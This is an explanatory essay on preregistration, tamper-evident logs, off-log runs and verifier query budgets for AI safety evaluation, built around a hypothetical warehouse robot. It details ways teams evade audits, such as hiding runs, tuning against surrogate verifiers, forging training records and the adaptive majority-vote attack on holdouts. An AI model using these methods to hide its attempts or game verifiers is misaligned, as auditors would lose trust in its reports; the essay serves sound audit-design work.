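Many papers that describe themselves as preregistered have weaker evidence of timing. *Layered Mutability* (2026), a study of AI agents that modify themselves, fixed its decision rule two days before the run, but the time was recorded only in a private repository. Git, the usual software for such repositories, takes the time from the author's own computer, and the author can change it before sharing the repository. The paper acknowledges this weakness and advises readers to treat the preregistration as self-asserted until the repository records are public. *LuthorSQL* (2026) also relies on its authors' own records, and in two cases the plan first appeared in the repository together with the results.

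Publishing planning documents later doesn't prove when they were written. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) lists the hashes and file times of its 16 planning documents, but notes this limitation.

Independent timestamps can also arrive too late. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) used OpenTimestamps, a service that records hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain. The record shows that a file existed by the time of a particular block. For three steps of the study, the block came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so the evidence for the order of events in those steps is the researchers' own logs. A team can avoid this by waiting for the block before starting the run.

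### Uptake in AI evaluation

Proposals for preregistering AI evaluations are now fairly common, but public evidence of their use is scarce. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of a voluntary guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. PRML's developer reports that the guide compares setting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration.

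*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, goes further and sets out a full procedure in six phases. Evaluators define their goals, design the evaluation and write a project plan, which they register in a time-stamped repository before collecting data. At the end they file a report explaining every departure from the plan. They may keep the registration private or share it only with a review board, so the procedure can be used for security-sensitive tests. Two of the ten authors work at the European Commission's AI Office. The paper illustrates the procedure with six cases, but five of them apply it to other researchers' finished studies, so the cases reveal little about how teams behave when the plan binds them.

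*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that collects public information about 635 AI benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Its records include a field for a link to a preregistration, and that field was empty for every benchmark. Readers therefore cannot get from a benchmark's public record to a plan, but some plans may exist elsewhere. The field appears to belong to the tool's own form, and the tool draws most of its information from existing documents, so the field may be empty partly because nobody has supplied a link. The paper also leaves commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems.

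An assurance firm told PRML's developer that it saw less need for an extra layer of proof because its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. Outsiders cannot easily check such private plans, and published reports often leave out even the pass mark. PRML's developer read all 29 case studies from a Singapore testing programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. A reader could work out the decision rule in three of them, and only one gave an explicit number. The developer has an interest in finding such gaps, but has published the assessment of each document for others to check.

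Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) point out in *Reproducibility* that AI conferences do not require preregistration either. NeurIPS, one of the largest, hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021, but these attracted few submissions compared with the main conference.

### What happened in medicine and social science

Medicine has the longest experience with preregistration. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry of clinical trials, opened in 2000. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8 percent).

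The timing fits the idea that registration stopped researchers from choosing a favourable outcome after seeing the results. But this is a correlation between two periods that also differed in other ways. For instance, ordinary care for heart disease improved, so a new treatment had less room to add a benefit.

Registration also doesn't ensure that researchers report what they registered. In the COMPare project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over about six weeks. They compared the outcomes in each of the 67 papers with those in the trial's protocol or registry entry. On average, the papers correctly reported 76 percent of the planned main outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones, and each added about five undeclared new outcomes. The team wrote to the journals about each of the 58 trials with discrepancies that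 needed correcting, and the journals published 23 of the letters. These comparisons are direct evidence of undisclosed changes, but they don't show how many of the changes researchers made to get a better result.

A registered report is a stricter form of preregistration in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared all 71 registered reports they could find in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports.

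A gap that large is hard to explain without selective reporting or selective publication in the ordinary papers. However, researchers chose their format, and they may have used registered reports for riskier hypotheses or to repeat doubtful findings. The format also removes the journal's preference for positive results, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the plan.

Ordinary preregistration, without that agreement to publish, has a weaker record. *Preregistration in Practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but the researchers did not find fewer positive results or smaller effects among them. Vaccaro wrongly cites this paper as evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results.

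An economics study suggests why results differ. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading journals for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one produces a significant result. Preregistered studies as a group showed similar signs of p-hacking to the others, but those with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less. This too is a correlation, and it may arise because careful researchers are more likely to write complete plans.

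None of these studies assigned preregistration at random, but together they suggest that a registry entry alone does little and that a detailed plan may do more, especially if someone other than the researcher enforces it. For the warehouse robot, registering only a title and pass mark would resemble the economics registrations that made no visible difference, while registering the full set of entries would be closer to the complete plans.

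### How teams get round a plan, and the replies

The simplest evasion is to register after seeing the results. A team tries thousands of controllers, finds one that passes, and then registers a plan to test it. A timestamp doesn't reveal this because the team doesn't need to backdate anything. Vaccaro would require teams to disclose the history of their earlier tuning. A dishonest team could still lie, but it would have to make a specific false statement that a former employee or a server record could contradict.

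Carro and colleagues suggest having outsiders review the plan before the run. If reviewers can insist on even small changes, results the team obtained in secret will no longer match the approved plan. In the warehouse, a reviewer might change the shift length or add another floor layout. This works best if the change affects the score, because a controller tuned for months to the same world model would probably still score well after a trivial change.

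Another way to counter evasion is to control access to the data. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026), a study of world models, had five public registrations and a log entry made before each access to real outcome data. A plan can also commit to testing a system or verifier that does not exist yet, so nobody could have seen its results.

Vague plans are harder to spot because they look like compliance. A promise to "select the best-performing safe controller" would allow almost any choice. The remedy is to write the plan so that a stranger could carry it out. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark of Norwegian law, had language models audit its draft plan before the first run. The audit found an exclusion rule stated only as a recommendation, hypotheses that nobody could test without asking the author, and answer formats that the scoring program could not read.

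Some researchers write parts of the plan as code or formulas. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) fixed in advance the rule for choosing which of two conclusions to lead with, and a script applied the rule to the results and printed the conclusion. The data supported only one of the three registered hypotheses, and the paper reports the failures. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) fixed one of its decision rules in algebra before the first compressed model existed. The warehouse team could register the script that reads the 100 bounds and selects the winner.

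A team can also register several plans and report only the one that worked. If each of ten plans has an independent 5 percent chance of passing an unsafe controller by luck, at least one will pass it about 40 percent of the time. Hashes make this easier because they hide how similar the plans are, and each plan would still have a valid timestamp.

An auditor therefore needs a complete list of the team's plans as well as proof of the plan the team reports. A public registry helps if every plan appears there under the developer's name and becomes readable after a fixed period, even if the team abandons it. The team could still register plans under another name. A verifier service could partly prevent this by refusing to score a controller until the team links that controller to a single open plan.

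The last evasion is to depart from the plan without saying so, as the COMPare project found in leading medical journals. Departures are often reasonable, so the remedy is to record them without erasing the original plan. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) keeps every amendment next to the criterion it changes and counts the amendments for each experiment. *norregel* published its plan about 13 minutes before the first attempted run, but released its list of models only after the runs had finished, later than the plan required. The paper lists this as a deviation, so readers can discount the result, because a team that publishes its list late could have dropped models that did badly.

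Disclosing a departure from the plan means more when it has a consequence. In their fourth study, Xu and Chen used a public registry but failed to record a set of hashes before the first call of the replication run. They therefore present all the results of that study as descriptive and claim no confirmed finding. PRML's developer was less strict with a public test of the project's own success, moving the deadline from December 2026 to February 2027 and widening the definition of success. The developer later posted a correction that explained both changes. The correction is honest, but the new test is still easier to pass than the old one.

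With the plan, its timestamp and the final report, an auditor can check much of this in an afternoon. They can recompute the hash, compare the timestamp with the time of the first verifier query, confirm the versions of the verifier and world model, and review each exclusion and rerun. To confirm that the team made only 100 submissions, they also need records from the verifier or from the team's computers.

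### Do plans stifle exploration?

Critics object that useful discoveries often come from unplanned work. One of the doctoral students in the trial of Hofman's form realised that he could not have preregistered his earlier research on language models, because he had not known what he was looking for. Researchers in a survey cited by Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams also reported more stress and longer projects with preregistration, although they still recommended it overall.

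Vaccaro replies that researchers may explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory and confirm them in a new, planned test. Horton and colleagues see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro answers that the low cost is a reason to preregister, because cost no longer limits how many versions a researcher tries.

Her answer suits the warehouse team well because it restricts what the team may present as evidence. The team can still explore freely during development and register only the evaluation that will support its safety claim, as long as it discloses how much tuning it did beforehand.

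A harder case arises when exploration shows that the plan is wrong. Suppose the team discovers the wet floor after 60 submissions. If it kept to the plan, it would certify a controller with a world model it knew to be false. It should instead correct the model, publish an amendment that gives the reason and the scores seen so far, and evaluate the controllers again. The 60 submissions should stay in the record as earlier tuning, because the team learned from them.

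The correction can also introduce selection. A team may look hard for errors that make its favourite controller seem dangerous and ignore those that make it seem safe. The amendment should therefore explain how the team found the error and what else it checked. The team should also apply the corrected model to every candidate.

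## What can an experiment log prove, and what about runs that never enter it?

A tamper-evident log can prove that an entry existed by a certain time and that nobody has changed or removed it since. It cannot prove log completeness, meaning that it contains every run it should. Missing runs make the correction for selection too small. In the normal model, if the warehouse team makes 1,000 submissions but logs only 100, an auditor who relies on the log will estimate the selection inflation at 1.77 points, when the true figure is 2.29.

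### Why ordinary trackers are weak evidence

Machine-learning teams commonly record their experiments with trackers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases. Developers add calls to the training program, each of which sends the tracker a setting, a score or a file. Weights & Biases streams this data directly to the cloud (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025, *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*). But Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, object that the experimenter still decides what to log, which runs to share and whether to edit the logs before sharing them.

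The warehouse team could leave the logging call out of one experiment, delete a run that went badly, or show the auditor a chart with only 12 of the 40 runs. None of this takes technical skill, and some of it is routine cleanup.

Even honest developers tend to log what helps them improve the model. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) covers 85 public projects that used or discussed tools for privacy, fairness, explainability or security. The projects' code called such tools 5,733 times, but the developers did not usually log the resulting measures, such as the strength of a privacy guarantee. An auditor of the warehouse robot could similarly find a record of training speed but not of which world model the verifier used.

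### A hash chain over five robot runs

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. For each new entry, the software hashes the entry together with the previous hash, so the result, called a link, depends on every earlier entry. Suppose the warehouse team has logged five runs. The links below are invented and cut to four characters.

| Run | Verifier's result | Previous link | New link |
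|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3,000 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 1 in 5,200 | 7c1e | b903 |
| 3 | 1 in 900 | b903 | 4ad8 |
| 4 | 1 in 8,100 | 4ad8 | e27f |
| 5 | 1 in 11,000 | e27f | 19b6 |

The team is embarrassed by run 3 and deletes it. Run 4 still gives 4ad8 as its previous link, but the entry before it now ends in b903, so anyone who checks the chain will see the break. To hide the break, the team has to change run 4's previous link to b903. That changes run 4's own link, which changes run 5's, and the chain no longer ends in 19b6.

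A computer can make all these changes in a fraction of a second, and the shortened chain will look valid. The chain protects against tampering by the team only if an outsider, such as a regulator, a timestamping service or a public log, already holds the value 19b6. As with a hashed plan, the contents can stay hidden from the outsider if each entry includes a long random number.

The timing of the deposit matters too. If the team deposits a link only after run 5, it can drop run 3 before then without leaving a trace. Depositing one after each run still lets the team abandon a run that is going badly and leave it out of the log. It is safest to deposit an entry before each run starts and another when it ends, so that the auditor can see when a run has started but has no recorded end.

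### Merkle trees and public logs

To check that run 3 belongs to a chain of a million entries, an auditor has to recompute every link from run 3 onwards. A Merkle tree requires much less computation. With eight runs, the software hashes each entry and then hashes the results in pairs, giving one value for runs 1 and 2, one for runs 3 and 4, and so on. It hashes those four values in pairs to get two, then hashes those two together to get a single value called the root.

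To prove that run 3 is in the tree, the log's keeper gives the auditor three hashes: those for run 4, runs 1 and 2, and runs 5 to 8. The auditor hashes run 3, combines the result with these hashes in order, and checks that the final hash matches the root. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes.

A similar proof shows that nobody has changed the earlier entries. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log held four runs, and it now holds eight. The keeper supplies the hash for runs 5 to 8. The auditor combines it with the old root, and if the result equals the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. The same method works for logs of other sizes, with a few more hashes.

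A transparency log is a public log built this way. Web browsers rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates. Rekor, which can hold PRML's evaluation plans, is also a transparency log. The operator could still cheat by showing one root to the auditor and a different one to everybody else. Outsiders therefore have to compare the roots they receive, or several independent parties have to sign each root before anyone accepts it.

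### K-Veritas

In the warehouse example, the team still writes the entries itself, so it could record a false result for run 3 from the start. Keita and Homan built a system called K-Veritas to address this. The researcher puts a short command in front of the one that starts the experiment. An observer program then records what the experiment prints, hashes the source files before and after the run, and samples processor, memory and graphics-card use every second. When the session closes, the program reduces the whole record to one hash and sends it to a separate attestation service.

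The service sees neither the data nor the results, and signs the hash with a key that the researcher never holds. Anyone can later check the signature without an account. Keita and Homan calculate that the chance of a false record passing this check is at most the chance of forging the signature plus the chance of finding two records with the same hash, both of which are practically zero. This bound applies only to the attackers the system is meant to stop.

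To discourage selective reporting, the service also registers every run made under the observer when the run ends, including failed and interrupted ones. The final report gives the number of runs and how many the researcher kept. One published record, for a small language model trained for 2 hours and 23 minutes, lists one run and no failures. An auditor could ask why that record contains only 7,200 hardware samples, since one per second over that time would give about 8,580. The sampler may simply stop after two hours.

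Keita and Homan concede that the system has several weaknesses. A researcher can feed the observer false readings by controlling the operating system, running the observer inside a simulated machine, or altering the hardware's built-in software. Anyone who steals the service's key can sign anything. The observer cannot detect runs made entirely outside it, and the system cannot assess whether an experiment was well designed.

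They argue that faking a run with a heavy computation takes most of the work of real research. This is less reassuring for verifier scores, because the observer reads the results from the program's printed output. The warehouse team could run an honest simulation and add one line that prints half the true risk. The signed record would include the hash of the altered code, but somebody would have to read the code to notice the line. K-Veritas also lets researchers withhold files and submit only their hashes.

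In the published records, one project has 22 separate reports, and the one that Keita and Homan show in detail lists a single run. The run count therefore seems to cover only one session, so a developer could open a new session for each attempt and show only the best. To count attempts, an auditor would need the service's full list of the developer's sessions. The listed run lasted only 1.8 seconds, which is too short for the hardware readings to show whether any real computation took place, and many verifier queries would be just as short.

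K-Veritas's developers wrote this account of it. They call it the "official" tool for the purpose and want conferences to require such records. The public registry held 43 records when they wrote.

### Logs for reviewers and for automated experiments

A simpler proposal is for reviewers to look at the logs that researchers already have. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, want authors to submit logs and learning curves for every experiment behind a paper's main claims. Reviewers would mark them as consistent with the paper, inconclusive, inconsistent or unavailable. The computer-vision conference CVPR 2026 already accepts optional Weights & Biases uploads, but mainly to track how much computing each paper's experiments use.

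This would catch careless errors and make fabrication harder, but reviewers would see only the runs that support the paper. Hicsonmez and colleagues list picking the best of several training attempts among the field's bad practices, but their proposal would not require logs of the discarded attempts. They also acknowledge that a log does not fully rule out leaked test data or a manipulated dataset. For the warehouse team, a log would confirm the winning bound but provide no information about the other 99.

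*Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) describes an automated system whose ledger includes discarded attempts. A language model proposes one change to a training program at a time. A separate control program checks that the change touches only permitted files, runs it, decides whether to keep it, and adds one record to the ledger whatever the outcome. The language model does not decide what is recorded. The control program also writes a marker file before each trial and deletes it when the trial is over. A crash leaves the marker in place, and no new trial can start until the crash is recorded in the ledger.

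Wong ran 1,445 trials on six tasks. The system kept 236 of the changes, about 16 percent. It discarded 662 that ran properly but brought no improvement, and the other 547 failed. All 120 trials in one group failed. Wong also found, from hashes of the starting files, that some experiments had not begun from a clean state, and reran them.

For comparison, Wong ran 50 trials with a program that logged only successes, and 43 of them left no record. This doesn't show how much such programs typically lose, because Wong chose one task where every trial fails and another where most do.

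The ledger records every experiment the language model runs, because the model cannot run one without the control program. It can miss experiments by Wong or anyone else who operates the control program, since they could run the same experiment without it. Keita and Homan's related tool for logging AI agents commits each entry to a hash chain before the action takes effect. Its guarantee covers only the kinds of action on a list that the operator fixes in advance. If a team uses an agent logged this way to tune its controllers, the auditor should confirm that the list covers every call to the verifier.

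### A sound log of an unreliable measurement

A log can be complete and unaltered while the measurements in it are worthless. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to use language models to judge partly finished solutions to arithmetic problems. They set in advance how consistent the judges had to be. Their software wrote to an append-only log before and after each request and recorded hashes of the request and the reply. At the end of each run, it hashed every file and locked the folder. They logged 52,988 attempted requests across the project.

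In one test, Zhu and Zhang sent a judge 100 requests and sent byte-identical copies the next day. Every request arrived, every reply had the right format, and the recorded information about the model was unchanged. But the judge returned the same ranking for only 78 of the 100, and the plan required 99. In another test, repeated rankings within the same session had a median correlation of 0.40, and the plan required 0.90. Neither judge passed, so they abandoned the original project.

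The log and the plan together did prevent the stability measure from being chosen after the results were known. The same 100 repeats agreed 95 percent of the time on the top choice, and about 99 percent of the time on which of two candidates ranked higher. A team choosing afterwards could have picked the second measure and called the judge almost perfectly stable.

Similarly, the warehouse team's log could record exactly what the verifier returned for each of 100 controllers without showing that the floor near the loading dock is wet.

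### Runs that never reach the log

An off-log run is an experiment done where the logging system cannot record it. The easiest way to do one is to use another machine, such as a home workstation or one rented through a second cloud account. If a team tries 900 controllers there, copies the ten most promising to the official machine, and logs only those runs, every entry in the log is true, but the log omits the 900 earlier trials.

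Subcontractors create the same gap without intending to deceive. If an outside firm tunes the controller's braking and delivers one version, the warehouse team may log it as a single candidate and never learn that the firm tried 300. Drug companies have the same problem with contract laboratories. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported a case in which a contract laboratory left some test data out of its notebooks and did not tell its client about failing results. The client could have accurately recorded everything it was told and still had wrong records.

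A surrogate verifier, a copy or imitation that the developer can query without the queries being counted, is harder to control. The developer can download the verifier and its world model if they are public. Otherwise, it may be able to build an imitation from the answers it has received, which is one reason to limit the detail of those answers. The official log will then show very few attempts because it omits the queries to the surrogate.

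Teams can also keep runs out of the log by labeling them as debugging. A developer may run a program dozens of times while fixing it and not want to log every attempt, but any run that returns a score is a query to the verifier. Even careful researchers have to decide which runs to count. Wong discloses that the total of 1,445 excludes development runs and brief trial runs.

### How inspectors find unofficial drug tests

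Drug regulators have dealt with hidden test results for years, and their rules are much stricter than those AI developers face. US drug manufacturers have to keep complete data from every test that bears on the quality of a batch. *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes "testing into compliance", in which a laboratory keeps testing until it gets the result it wants. The FDA prohibits both this practice and disguising such tests as equipment checks.

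Many cases involve chromatography, which separates a sample into its ingredients and measures each one. Each run is called an injection. Analysts can legitimately run the instrument before the official test to check that it is stable. But if they use the real sample, they also learn whether the batch will pass.

FDA's *Ava Inc* (2026), a warning letter to an Illinois drug maker, describes an analyst who injected a sample unofficially and got a result outside the permitted range. After a second unofficial injection, the analyst repeated the test from another position in the instrument, got a passing result and reported it. The laboratory notebook had no record of the samples behind the failures. In another test both results passed, and the company reported the better one. The company's written procedure required a trial injection and said it was "only for information purposes".

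Inspectors found the unofficial results because the instrument had stored them under the position analysts used for trials. They found other deleted test files in a computer's recycle bin. They also compared the daily usage log with one instrument's audit trail, an automatic record of who did what and when. The log showed tests on that instrument between 23 and 30 September 2025, but the trail showed no activity. An analyst said the system often crashed. The trail may have lost real tests, or the log may have recorded tests that never happened, and either would make the records unreliable.

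Other laboratories have tampered with the audit trail or worked without one. FDA (2022) cited a testing laboratory that ran its instrument with the trail switched off and whose staff could delete sequences of data. Ofni Systems, a vendor, reproduces extracts from other FDA letters. One concerns analysts who made more injections than the procedure required and deleted the undesirable ones, which the audit trail showed. Another concerns a company that had a folder named "Test" with no audit trail. Staff had deleted data from it, and the company could not establish what the tests were. Ofni Systems' *Data Integrity* describes a further case, in which the trail showed that analysts had changed the clock on their instruments.

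These practices continue although FDA has objected to them publicly for years. Brennan (2019), in *FDA Adds New Q&As to Lab Controls Section of CGMP Guidance*, reported the agency's position that it is never appropriate to inject a sample to get an unofficial pass or fail. In 2026 FDA sent a warning letter to Spa De Soleil, a California company that, according to RAPS, kept testing to obtain passing results. Warning letters cover only the laboratories that inspectors caught, so they cannot show how many others went undetected.

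Several practices in the FDA guide would transfer easily to verifier logs. The guide recommends that people responsible for the results should not be able to alter files and settings. It also suggests issuing numbered blank forms and accounting for all of them, and FDA expects laboratories to record and explain aborted injections. The warehouse team could similarly issue a serial number before each run starts and explain every number that has no result.

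The rule on equipment checks is the most useful of these for debugging. Laboratories should normally check an instrument with a standard solution of known composition. If they use a real sample, it should come from a different batch. The warehouse team could similarly debug its software with a reference controller whose score is already known. It would learn whether the program works without learning anything about a new candidate. Any run that involves a new candidate would count, whatever its label. *FDA Warning Letter* describes how the FDA took a similar position when it rejected one company's defence that certain tests were for information only.

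The comparison with drug testing has limits. A drug sample has to be tested in a laboratory with the right instrument, and FDA inspectors can enter that laboratory and examine its computers, including records the company never meant them to see. But a developer can evaluate a robot controller on a rented machine in another country and close the account the same day, which may leave inspectors no equivalent place to search.

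### Accepting only signed scores

The simplest remedy is to accept only scores signed by an independent service that runs the verifier. The service would sign each result together with the controller's hash, the verifier's version and a serial number for that developer. The team could not report a result from a run outside this service's log, because it would have no signature for it. If the winning score has serial number 100, the auditor can ask the service for the other 99 results without relying on the team to be honest about its own log.

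The team can still learn from runs outside the log. If it has a copy of the verifier, it can try 1,000 controllers in private and submit only the best, which will carry serial number 1. Fresh simulations by the service would remove any luck from that score, but the service would still sign a score inflated by the world model's mistake about the floor. Signed scores therefore give a complete count of the controllers tried only when the team has no good substitute for the official verifier.

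### Reconciling the log with computing time

An auditor can look for runs missing from the log by comparing it with a record that someone else keeps for another purpose, as the inspectors at Ava did when they compared the usage log with the audit trail. Computing centres and cloud companies keep such records because they charge for the use of their machines. Padovani and colleagues note that many centres give each project a fixed allowance of computing time, so an independent total of the time used often exists already.

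Suppose each warehouse controller takes 10 hours to train and 2 to verify on one processor. The 100 candidates in the log should account for 1,200 hours. If the computing bill shows 3,000 hours, the team has to explain the other 1,800, which would be enough for 150 more candidates.

The method works less well in a large company. If the team shares a cluster that delivers 100,000 hours a month and the usage records are accurate to 5 percent, 5,000 hours could go unexplained, which is enough to hide more than 400 candidates. The method fails altogether when attempts use as little compute as Vaccaro's prompt variations. It also covers only the accounts that the auditor knows about.

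The log may contain clues to missing runs. If controller 40 uses a braking setting of 0.1 and controller 41 uses 0.0374, somebody probably tried values in between. The team may have had a good reason to choose 0.0374, such as a calculation or a published value, so the jump justifies asking about missing runs but does not prove there were any.

### Repeating a sample of runs

An auditor can test whether log entries are true by repeating some of the runs. If 10 of 100 entries are false and the auditor repeats 10 at random, the chance of picking at least one false entry is about 67 percent. If only one entry is false, the chance is 10 percent. The auditor should therefore always repeat the winning run and choose the rest at random. Repeating runs cannot detect missing entries, because the auditor can only pick runs that are in the log.

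Checking a log by rerunning its experiments also requires working code and a tolerance for harmless differences. Keita and Homan cite a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at security conferences, of which only about 18 percent came with code that ran. In Zhu and Zhang's test, 22 of 100 identical requests produced a different ranking without any tampering. An auditor who treated every mismatch as fraud would accuse honest teams, but a tolerance wide enough to allow for such large differences would hide small falsifications. The team should measure the normal variation first and state the tolerance in its plan.

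Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, was meant to let an auditor check a record of training. The developer saves the model's state at intervals, along with the order of the data, and the auditor repeats a few intervals to see whether each saved state leads to the next. Computers round numbers slightly differently, so the auditor has to accept a near match. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 that a cheat could exploit this margin to forge a training history with less work than real training, and Fang and colleagues published further attacks in 2023.

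Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a related scheme to enforce rules on very large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to match each fingerprint to a training record that inspectors could partly repeat. The same year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed methods for checking whether a model had been trained on the data its developer claimed. Shavit's scheme could in principle detect undeclared work, because inspectors start from the chips instead of the log. But it was designed for runs that occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks, and a warehouse team could tune its controller on a single workstation that no inspector would sample.

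### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation addresses some of the attacks that K-Veritas cannot stop. A chip with a built-in secret key signs a statement of which software it has loaded. If the team has altered the observer or the operating system, the statement will not match the approved version. Keita and Homan plan to add this to K-Veritas. The auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the key instead of the team's system administrator.

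The signed statement covers only the chip that made it. A developer who wants to hide 900 attempts will run them on a machine without attestation, and the statements from the official machine will still be accurate. Attestation is more useful on the verifier's side. The service that signs the scores could use it to show developers and auditors that it is running the published counting software, which gives every query a serial number, including queries that crash. Secure hardware can also keep a verifier secret while it evaluates a candidate, which would make it harder for developers to get a copy and tune against it off the log.

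## How does counting and capping queries limit what a developer learns from a verifier?

The operator of a verifier service can both record and limit the answers that developers receive. The verifier and its test cases stay on the operator's machines, and the developer signs in under a checked identity to submit a controller. The service logs the submission, runs the verifier and returns an answer of limited detail, such as a pass or a score rounded to the nearest percentage point. Each submission uses one query from the developer's budget, and the service returns no more answers once the budget runs out.

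A safe query budget depends on how much each answer reveals and on whether the queries are adaptive, meaning that the developer chooses them based on earlier answers.

### Why adaptive queries are worse

Suppose the warehouse verifier includes a fixed set of 10,000 scenes. The robot should stop in half of them and carry on in the other half, and the service returns the share that a controller gets right. The scenes are a random sample of real situations, so a score should be close to the controller's accuracy in the real warehouse.

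If the team fixes k controllers before seeing any scores, the chance that any score on n scenes is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). With 400 controllers and 10,000 scenes, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every score is within 0.022 of the truth. Testing 4,000 controllers would widen that margin only to 0.024, because the largest error grows roughly in proportion to √(log k / n).

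This reasoning fails for adaptive queries, because the later controllers depend on the scenes that will score them. The error can then grow in proportion to √(k/n), which is about 0.2 for the same numbers, ignoring constants. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. In the warehouse it would work as follows:

1. Submit 400 controllers that decide at random, but always make the same decision in the same scene.
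2. Keep the 200 or so that scored above 50 percent.
3. Build a final controller that makes the decision most of those 200 would make in each scene.

Each controller the team keeps is right, by luck, about 0.4 percentage points more often than chance on these scenes. The majority vote combines these small advantages, so the final controller should score about 54.5 percent, compared with about 51.5 percent for the best single guesser. With 10,000 random submissions, the majority vote would score about 71 percent and the best single guesser about 52 percent. On new scenes, the majority vote would be right only half the time, because it combines random guesses.

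Developers do not normally submit random controllers, but they do something similar when they keep and combine every change that raised the score.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where contestants mainly need to know the best score so far. The operator picks a step, such as 0.02, and handles each submission in this way:

1. Score the submission on the hidden test set.
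2. If the score beats the best so far by more than the step, round it to a multiple of the step, publish it and make it the new best.
3. Otherwise, return the old best again.

A score between 0 and 1 can rise by 0.02 only about 50 times, so the developer gets new scores only about 50 times, however many controllers they submit. Everything they learn fits in a short list of which submissions set a record and what each record was. So few lists are possible that the argument for fixed queries still works if it covers every controller the developer might submit after seeing any of them.

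With a suitable step, the published best differs from the true best by at most a constant times the cube root of log(kn)/n. For 400 queries on 10,000 scenes this is about 0.12, ignoring the constant, a modest improvement on the 0.2 given by √(k/n). For a million queries it is still only 0.13, whereas √(k/n) would be 10, beyond the range of the score. The guarantee doesn't cover controllers that set no record, and the team gets no estimate for those. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n), even when the team fixes all its submissions in advance.

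The Ladder is weaker when the test set is small. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) simulated 120 cases, each with 1,000 measurements unrelated to the outcome, and used about a third of the cases for the leaderboard. In each round, the attacker submitted one model for every unused measurement, saw which submission was the last to improve on the best score, and added its measurement to the model. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the leaderboard showed an error of about 0.4, but the model's error on new data would have been close to 1, no better than always predicting the average. The attacker could submit without limit, so an operator with few test cases needs a query cap as well as the Ladder.

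### The Shaky Ladder

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes a way to get more information out of the Ladder. Random guessers soon stop setting records, because each record is harder to beat than the last. But an attacker who already knows the right decision in some easy scenes can deliberately get those wrong at first, then correct a few more with each submission. The submissions keep setting records, so the service keeps publishing new scores.

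Hardt's randomised version, the Shaky Ladder, adds noise to the score it compares, to the threshold and to the score it publishes:

1. Score the submission on the hidden test set and add random noise.
2. Compare the result with a threshold, which is the best so far plus the step and some noise of its own.
3. If the noisy score is above the threshold, publish the test score with fresh noise, make it the new best and draw new noise for the threshold.
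4. Otherwise, return the old best.

The method relies on differential privacy, which uses noise to limit how much the published scores can depend on any single scene. A developer who learns little about individual scenes cannot tune a controller to them. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.4), where n is the number of scenes, compared with n^(−1/3) for the original. Halving the error therefore takes about 5.7 times as many scenes instead of eight.

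Hardt proves that no method can beat the original Ladder's rate if the scores it publishes stay close to the actual test scores, so a better guarantee requires distorting the scores somewhat. In his simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralised the majority attack. For 10,000 scenes, that is three percentage points, so an honest team could not reliably tell a real gain of two points from noise.

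### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, consider a developer who can use a training set freely while the operator keeps a hidden holdout set. Their reusable holdout, Thresholdout, checks whether a result on the training set also appears on the holdout. The operator sets a threshold, such as 0.04, and a budget for overfitting. For each query, the service takes these steps:

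1. If the budget is spent, return nothing.
2. Score the controller on both sets.
3. If the scores differ by less than the threshold plus some noise, return the training score.
4. Otherwise, return the holdout score plus noise, deduct one from the budget and draw new noise for the threshold.

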